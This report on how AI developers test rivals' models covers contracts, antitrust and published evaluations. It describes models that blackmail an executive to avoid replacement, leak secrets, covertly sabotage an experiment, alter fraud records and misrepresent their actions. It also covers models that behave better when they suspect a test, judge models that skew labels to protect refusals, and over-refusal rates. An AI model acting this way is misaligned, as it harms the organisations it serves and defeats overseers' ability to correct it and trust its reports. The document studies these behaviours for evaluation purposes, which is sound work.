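Some warnings would be wrong. Suppose a rival runs 40 independent checks on a model with no faults, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The owner's lawyers would want a written answer to each false alarm. If the contract allowed a formal warning only when a check failed again in a second, independent run, the chance would fall to about 10%. Repetition only reduces errors due to chance, though, so a judge model that misclassifies one company's style of refusal would probably do so again.

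A change in the law could weaken the lawyers' objection. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in strict liability, under which AI companies would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. A rival's warning would then matter much less to whether a company owed anything, although it might still increase the damages. Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work and could limit open-source development.

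Ehsan also cites trade secrets and distillation as obstacles, because a tester learns where a model breaks and can collect its replies. These objections are strong for an unreleased model, which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, do not share with one another. For a model already on sale, the tester would learn little that a paying customer could not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also cooperate against distillation by sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors' attempts.

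### Whether rivals need an antitrust exemption

Lawyers have warned that coordination between the largest AI labs could count as restricting output, which can violate US competition law, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

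The two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models, and competition authorities worry most about agreements among leading companies to limit or delay output. Testing a model that is already on sale doesn't restrict anyone's output, provided each company decides alone what to do about the results, so Lehane's view is plausible for the contract OpenAI discussed with Anthropic.

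It is less convincing for Musk's plan. Competitors with early access would learn what a company was about to release and roughly when. If a release had to wait until they were satisfied, they could also delay a product that threatened their own.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the standards for everyone else. A testing contract between two companies would give them no formal power over Cohere, but large customers might start to expect a model to have a rival's approval before they bought it. Opening the contract to any developer on the same terms would address much of this objection.

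Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The exemption would cover some of the 2025 exercise, such as the tests of covert sabotage and scheming. It would probably not cover the results on flattery, needless refusals or false statements about real people, so companies that repeated the whole exercise would still depend partly on Lehane being right. In September, Claims Journal reported that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

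### How OpenAI ended and then renewed Cursor's supply

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy the start-up that makes Cursor for $60 billion in shares, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime.

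OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a way to compete and strengthened Codex. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

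Cursor had negotiated its own contract with OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership and capped the notice period. OpenAI gave the maximum notice, so Cursor had 76 days' notice, while Windsurf had less than a week when Anthropic withdrew most of its supply of Claude in 2025. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying for their own API keys.

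When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the new agreement followed on 2 December, the same week SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two teams. It did not explain in its announcement what the protections or the progress were. The protections might limit what SpaceX stores, who can read it or what SpaceX may train on. Neither company had disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

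### What a supply contract can tell testers

Grok Build handles every reply it shows a programmer, so SpaceX is well placed to collect Astra's output and train its own Grok models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accepted this risk, with added protections, even though SpaceX's owner had admitted breaking OpenAI's terms. The risk of distillation therefore does not always prevent a contract between rivals, and it should be easier to manage with Anthropic, which had already tested OpenAI's models once without any public complaint about distillation.

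However, OpenAI had much more to gain from SpaceX than from a safety tester. A supply contract brings in revenue and keeps programmers using OpenAI's models, and those programmers would have noticed a cutoff immediately. A safety tester pays for a modest number of requests and may then publish something embarrassing. OpenAI's willingness to do joint technical work with a large customer is weak evidence that it would do the same with a competitor's safety team.

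No reported term of the December agreement gives SpaceX the right to test Astra for safety or publish the results. Testing through Grok Build would also be a poor substitute for API access, because the tool's own instructions and code would affect how Astra behaved.

The stronger protections could even make testing harder. A tester has to store replies, pass them to a judge model and publish excerpts, while a supplier worried about distillation wants as few copies of the replies as possible. If the agreement allows SpaceX to use Astra's replies only to serve the programmer who asked for them, xAI's safety staff could not study them. A testing contract would need an explicit exception for this work.

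Testers could usefully copy the notice period. In 76 days they could finish a round like the 2025 exercise and, if the contract allowed it, save a last set of replies for later comparison. The ownership clause would be useful too. If a developer bought an outside evaluator that was testing a competitor's model, the competitor would need a way to end the evaluator's access.

A promise about outputs is still hard to enforce. In its August notice, OpenAI supported its claim about xAI with Musk's testimony, which it had only because the two sides were in court. If OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreement, each would have had to trust the other to delete the data, unless they gave an auditor access to the testers' computers.

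## Scores that developers publish for rivals' models without their help

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have signed their testing contract, but a developer doesn't need a contract to test a rival's released models. It can pay for API access like any other customer, run its tests and publish the scores. The rival then doesn't relax its filters or advise on settings, and it may not see the results until they are published.

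Most of the published examples come from Anthropic. They include a study of blackmail in sixteen models, a study of how twelve models handle conflicting values, and Petri, a free tool anyone can use to run a similar audit.

### The sixteen-model study of blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent deliberately harming the organisation it works for to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 had recently made news by blackmailing a supervisor in a simulation described in its system card. The study put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into similar situations.

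Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, the system prompt told Alex to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was shifting to a global strategy, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that had the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that no board member would be available in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic ruled out these alternatives so that misbehaviour would take one countable form.

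Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts, with some help from simple text matching. Anthropic also told every model to think through its next steps in writing, so it had some reasoning to read even from models whose APIs withhold their private reasoning. The pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour, because when Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone and the only lapse was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

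The table gives the results for half of the models in three versions of the test.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking secrets: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
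| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on the scenario. GPT-4.1 looks much safer than Claude Opus 4 when the only threat is replacement, but much more dangerous when the test is whether it leaks military blueprints to a competitor. A developer could have made either model look better by publishing only one of these columns, but Anthropic published all three.

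Even so, its first chart showed only five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%, but seven of the sixteen models scored lower, including three of Anthropic's own.

### Why o3 and o4-mini had a different test

Anthropic left OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini out of the main results of its blackmail test because the models misread the prompts and invented facts, according to iAfrica. In an adapted scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%, as reported in *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The article suggested that the rates might be low because OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its safety rules before they answer.

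That may be true, but the new scenario could also explain the difference. Removing the conflict of goals cut GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to about zero, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's from zero to 12%. Comparing o3's 9% with GPT-4.1's 80% therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the rewrite. Separating them would require GPT-4.1's rate on the adapted version.

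In a further 500 runs, Anthropic told its own model, Claude Opus 4, to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Without the same experiment on GPT-4o, nobody can tell whether that model's 15% rate in the main scenario reflects restraint or a suspicion that it was being tested.

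### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts between values

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the rules in these specifications conflict. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and involved researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company.

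The researchers started from 3,307 values that Anthropic had found Claude expressing in real conversations. They paired these values and generated more than 300,000 requests that made it hard for a model to satisfy both values in a pair. In one, an internet provider asks whether to charge poorer areas less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

They sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and judge models scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, which is zero if all the models get the same score and reaches its maximum of 3 if six get 0 and six get 6. At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 some models favoured a value that others opposed.

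On the most divisive requests, the Claude models refused up to seven times as often as the other models, usually with an explanation and an alternative. OpenAI's o3 most often refused without elaborating. Grok 4 gave the most outlying answers, partly because it accepted requests that other models treated as harmful.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which their design leans towards Claude. The values came from Claude's traffic, so the questions depend on distinctions that Claude tends to draw. Claude models also did most of the judging. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, the three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge passed half of the answers, two judges would have agreed about 71% of the time,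 compared with 50% by chance.

The refusal pattern is the most believable of the comparisons because OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, also found in 2025 that Claude refused far more often than OpenAI's models, although its tests used factual questions. The compliance check covered only OpenAI's specification and five OpenAI models. It found that all five broke the rules together 5 to 13 times more often in the high-disagreement scenarios. That could help OpenAI repair its rules, but it doesn't show how often Claude breaks Anthropic's.

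### Petri, a public version of Anthropic's auditor

In October 2025 Anthropic released a public tool, described in *Petri* (2025), that is much like the automated auditor it had used in that summer's exercise. Users can write their own seed instructions for the scenarios. The auditor can go back and try another approach if the first one fails, and a judge model scores each transcript on up to 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

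For its first results, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took turns as auditor and judge, so each tested model produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 from xAI and Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning.

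Rotating the judges was a clear improvement on Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise, in which a Claude model scored all the models. It also let Anthropic see where the judges disagreed. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other developers' models. The procedure still wasn't neutral, because Anthropic had tuned the judging instructions for Claude Opus 4.1.

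Averaging over judges does not fully cancel such favouritism. Two of the five judges were Claude models, two were OpenAI's and one was Google's. If each judge scored its own company's models 0.05 too low, where lower means safer, the average would be 0.02 too low for Claude and OpenAI models and 0.01 too low for Google's. The averages for Grok 4 and Kimi K2 would not change, because neither xAI nor Moonshot had a judge on the panel.

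Anthropic warned that Kimi K2's audit results were also harder to interpret because the model, which it reached through OpenRouter, often got the format for using tools wrong. A failed tool request can make a model seem to lie about what it has done, as in the 2025 exercise.

### Newer versions of Petri

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the January 2026 release, which added 70 seed instructions and changes meant to make the scenarios look less like tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 now had the best scores, which were similar. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Grok 4 often took such steps and then misrepresented them when questioned.

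Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the rewritten test. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed them. A lower score on version 2 than on version 1 therefore does not prove that a model improved.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. Version 3 has an optional component, Dish, that can test a model with the system prompt and scaffold it has in real use. An outsider can test a rival's product this way only if it can obtain both.

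Petri's reliability with other companies' models has also depended on its version. Some providers rejected the way an earlier release defined tools, and Meridian Labs' change notes list Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok among the affected models. A later release fixed this. Before version 3.0.6, the run crashed if the judge refused to score a transcript. Since then, the transcript has stayed in the record without a score. A judge is most likely to refuse the worst transcripts, so averaging only the scored ones may make a model look safer than it was.

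The handover gives Petri an independent maintainer. But when Anthropic uses Petri to test a rival's model, Anthropic still picks the scenarios, judges and settings.

### Rivals' scores in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. At least one of its system cards has an "External comparison" section in the behavioural audit. *Petri*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a comparison across developers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. It gives the number of scenarios as 362, probably by mistake, because Petri 2.0 had 181 seed instructions and running each with two auditors gives 362 transcripts.

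Developers' main safety claims usually compare a new model with their own earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model because it beat Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the company's audit. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra likewise compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside the 2025 exercise, safety scores that OpenAI or Google has published for a competitor's model are hard to find. Anthropic has therefore chosen the method for most cross-lab findings, and no competitor has published a comparable body of work to offset its choices.

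Developers disclose different amounts of detail about these comparisons. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic named the auditors and judges, gave the number of scenarios, and said that it used each model's default sampling settings and ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning. It did not give the dates of the runs or the number of requests that providers' filters had blocked. An outside researcher could approximate the test, but could not tell which version of a model had answered or whether a filter had improved its score.

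Developers also make mistakes when testing their own models. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. It recorded the correction in a dated log. A rival that misconfigured Astra would be less likely to notice, since it would not know what scores to expect.

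### Can a competitor's ranking be trusted?

A developer that publishes a comparison sells one of the products in it. A good ranking helps it win customers, and a bad one may go unpublished without outsiders knowing. The usual reply is that Anthropic has published unfavorable results about its own models. Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest rate in the main scenario of Anthropic's blackmail tests, and Bowman and colleagues rated OpenAI's o3 as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better.

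Anthropic included its own model in the blackmail results, which is some evidence of fairness, but less than it first seems, because the public already knew that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed someone in a test. Fortune described the sixteen-model study as aiming to show that the behaviour was typical of the industry's leading models, a message that suited Anthropic. The finding can still be right, and the high rates across several companies support it.

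Testers influence the results most through their choice of scenarios. Anthropic developed the blackmail scenarios by rewriting prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 were more likely to misbehave. A high rate in a rival's model is therefore more convincing, because nobody had searched for that model's weaknesses. A low rate is much less informative. Qwen3-235B's 9% blackmail rate may only mean that a scenario tuned on Claude did not suit it, and its 76% rate for leaking secrets supports this interpretation.

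Anthropic has tuned at least one of its scenarios on a rival's model as well as on Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as research agents in an AI company about to run an experiment the agent had reason to object to. They developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none. The tuning probably explains some of Gemini's higher rate, but it can't explain all of it, because the scenario was also tuned on Opus 4.5, which interfered openly in 8 runs but never hid what it did.

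In a second scenario, a company founder asks the agent to hide evidence of fraud. Lynch and colleagues tuned this scenario mostly on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the worst results came from models they had not tuned it on. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, compared with 2 for Opus 4.5. This is better evidence against DeepSeek V4 than the sabotage test is against Gemini. The researchers warned that 20 runs were too few to rank models.

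A scenario can also start to favour the tester as it ages. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the rate rose to about 7%. A customer cannot run that check on a competitor's model through an API. If Anthropic published a new ranking on the old scenario, it would be comparing its own models, which it had worked to improve on that kind of test, with rivals that might not have had the same attention.

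### Claude as a judge of other models

The tester also chooses the judge model, and the most troubling evidence about Claude judges comes from Anthropic's own researchers. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The judges only had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt included a statement that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to refuse.

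Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their answers, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The error rate of Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false "compliant" label would itself train future models not to refuse. The transcripts had not changed, so the stated use of the label caused most of the errors.

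This doesn't mean Claude mislabels most transcripts in a cross-lab test. The researchers picked refusals that Claude tends to regard as morally important, and a published comparison doesn't normally tell the judge that its labels will be used to retrain a model. Stricter definitions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, though it then often declined to give a label. But a judge that can guess a test's purpose might still skew its scores, and readers would see only the average. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the rates in their other scenarios, which removes this problem when the tester is Anthropic. GPT-5.5 may introduce a similar problem with OpenAI's models, given what Petri's first results suggested about GPT-5.

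### Reruns by outsiders

Anthropic released the code for the sixteen-model study and invited others to replicate it. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, because a competitor that doubts its score can inspect the prompts and rerun them with its own settings. Zhang and colleagues also released their scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts.

No independent rerun on the same sixteen models seems to have overturned Anthropic's ranking. Outsiders have tried variants of the blackmail scenario, but mostly on newer models or on one model at a time, so their results cannot show how the models of June 2025 compared. Petri's first results broadly matched those of the 2025 exercise, but Anthropic ran both with much the same method, so an error in the method could have affected both. UK AISI independently uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage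 AI research, but it asks its own questions, so its results do not check Anthropic's scores.

The developers' own tests provide the best evidence that such rankings are fragile. GPT-4.1 moved from near the bottom of one column to near the top of another when Anthropic changed the scenario. In the 2025 exercise, o3 lost its lead over the Claude models when a different auditor tested them.

Published code also becomes less useful for checking results once the original models are unavailable. The sixteen-model study's charts label one model only "Gemini-2.5-Pro", and Google served more than one version under that name in the spring of 2025. Someone who reran the code later and got 60% instead of 95% could not tell from the charts whether Anthropic had made a mistake or Google had changed the model.

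### What a report must state

An outsider who wants to check a published score needs enough detail to repeat the test, and enough of the test records to recheck the score if the model is no longer available.

| A report should give | Otherwise a reader can't tell |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, the name returned, the platform and the dates | Which version answered, and whether a fault or update fell within the test |
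| The system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning setting for each model | Whether a rival ran in a weaker or less familiar mode |
| The number of blocked, redirected, failed and unscored runs, and how the tester counted them | Whether the model or a filter produced a low rate |
| Every scenario, and the models used to develop it | Whether the tester searched equally hard for each model's faults |
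| Any scenario altered for one model, with its results listed separately | Whether two rates come from the same test |
| The number of runs, with a range for chance | Whether a gap between two models means anything |
| The scaffold's version and each model's rate of tool errors | Whether confusion passed for deception, or for good behaviour |
| The judge model, its instructions and the scores from each judge | Whether a judge favoured its own company's models |
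| The complete transcripts | Whether the judge read them correctly |
| The tester's commercial interest, and any reply from the model's owner | Who had reason to want the result, and whether the owner disputes it |

Most of these steps take little work. A script can save the returned model name and the date with every reply. Listing the models used to develop a scenario takes one sentence, and Lynch and colleagues did so for each of their rate comparisons. They also reported the number of runs and how much the rates could vary by chance, and posted the transcripts publicly.

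If the report can include only some of this, the transcripts matter most. Another researcher can use them to have a different judge score the same conversations, without an account with the model's owner and even after the owner retires the model. A rival's terms may limit how much a tester can publish, and harmful replies may need editing, but the tester can deposit the full set with a body such as UK AISI and publish whatever can be made public.

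Transcripts do not show what happened on the owner's servers, so the tester could send the owner the times and identifiers of its requests a few weeks before publication and ask whether any filter, fault or change of version had affected them. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results in this way in 2025, under an agreement. A competitor testing as an ordinary customer can do the same, and publish the owner's answer or report that the owner did not reply.
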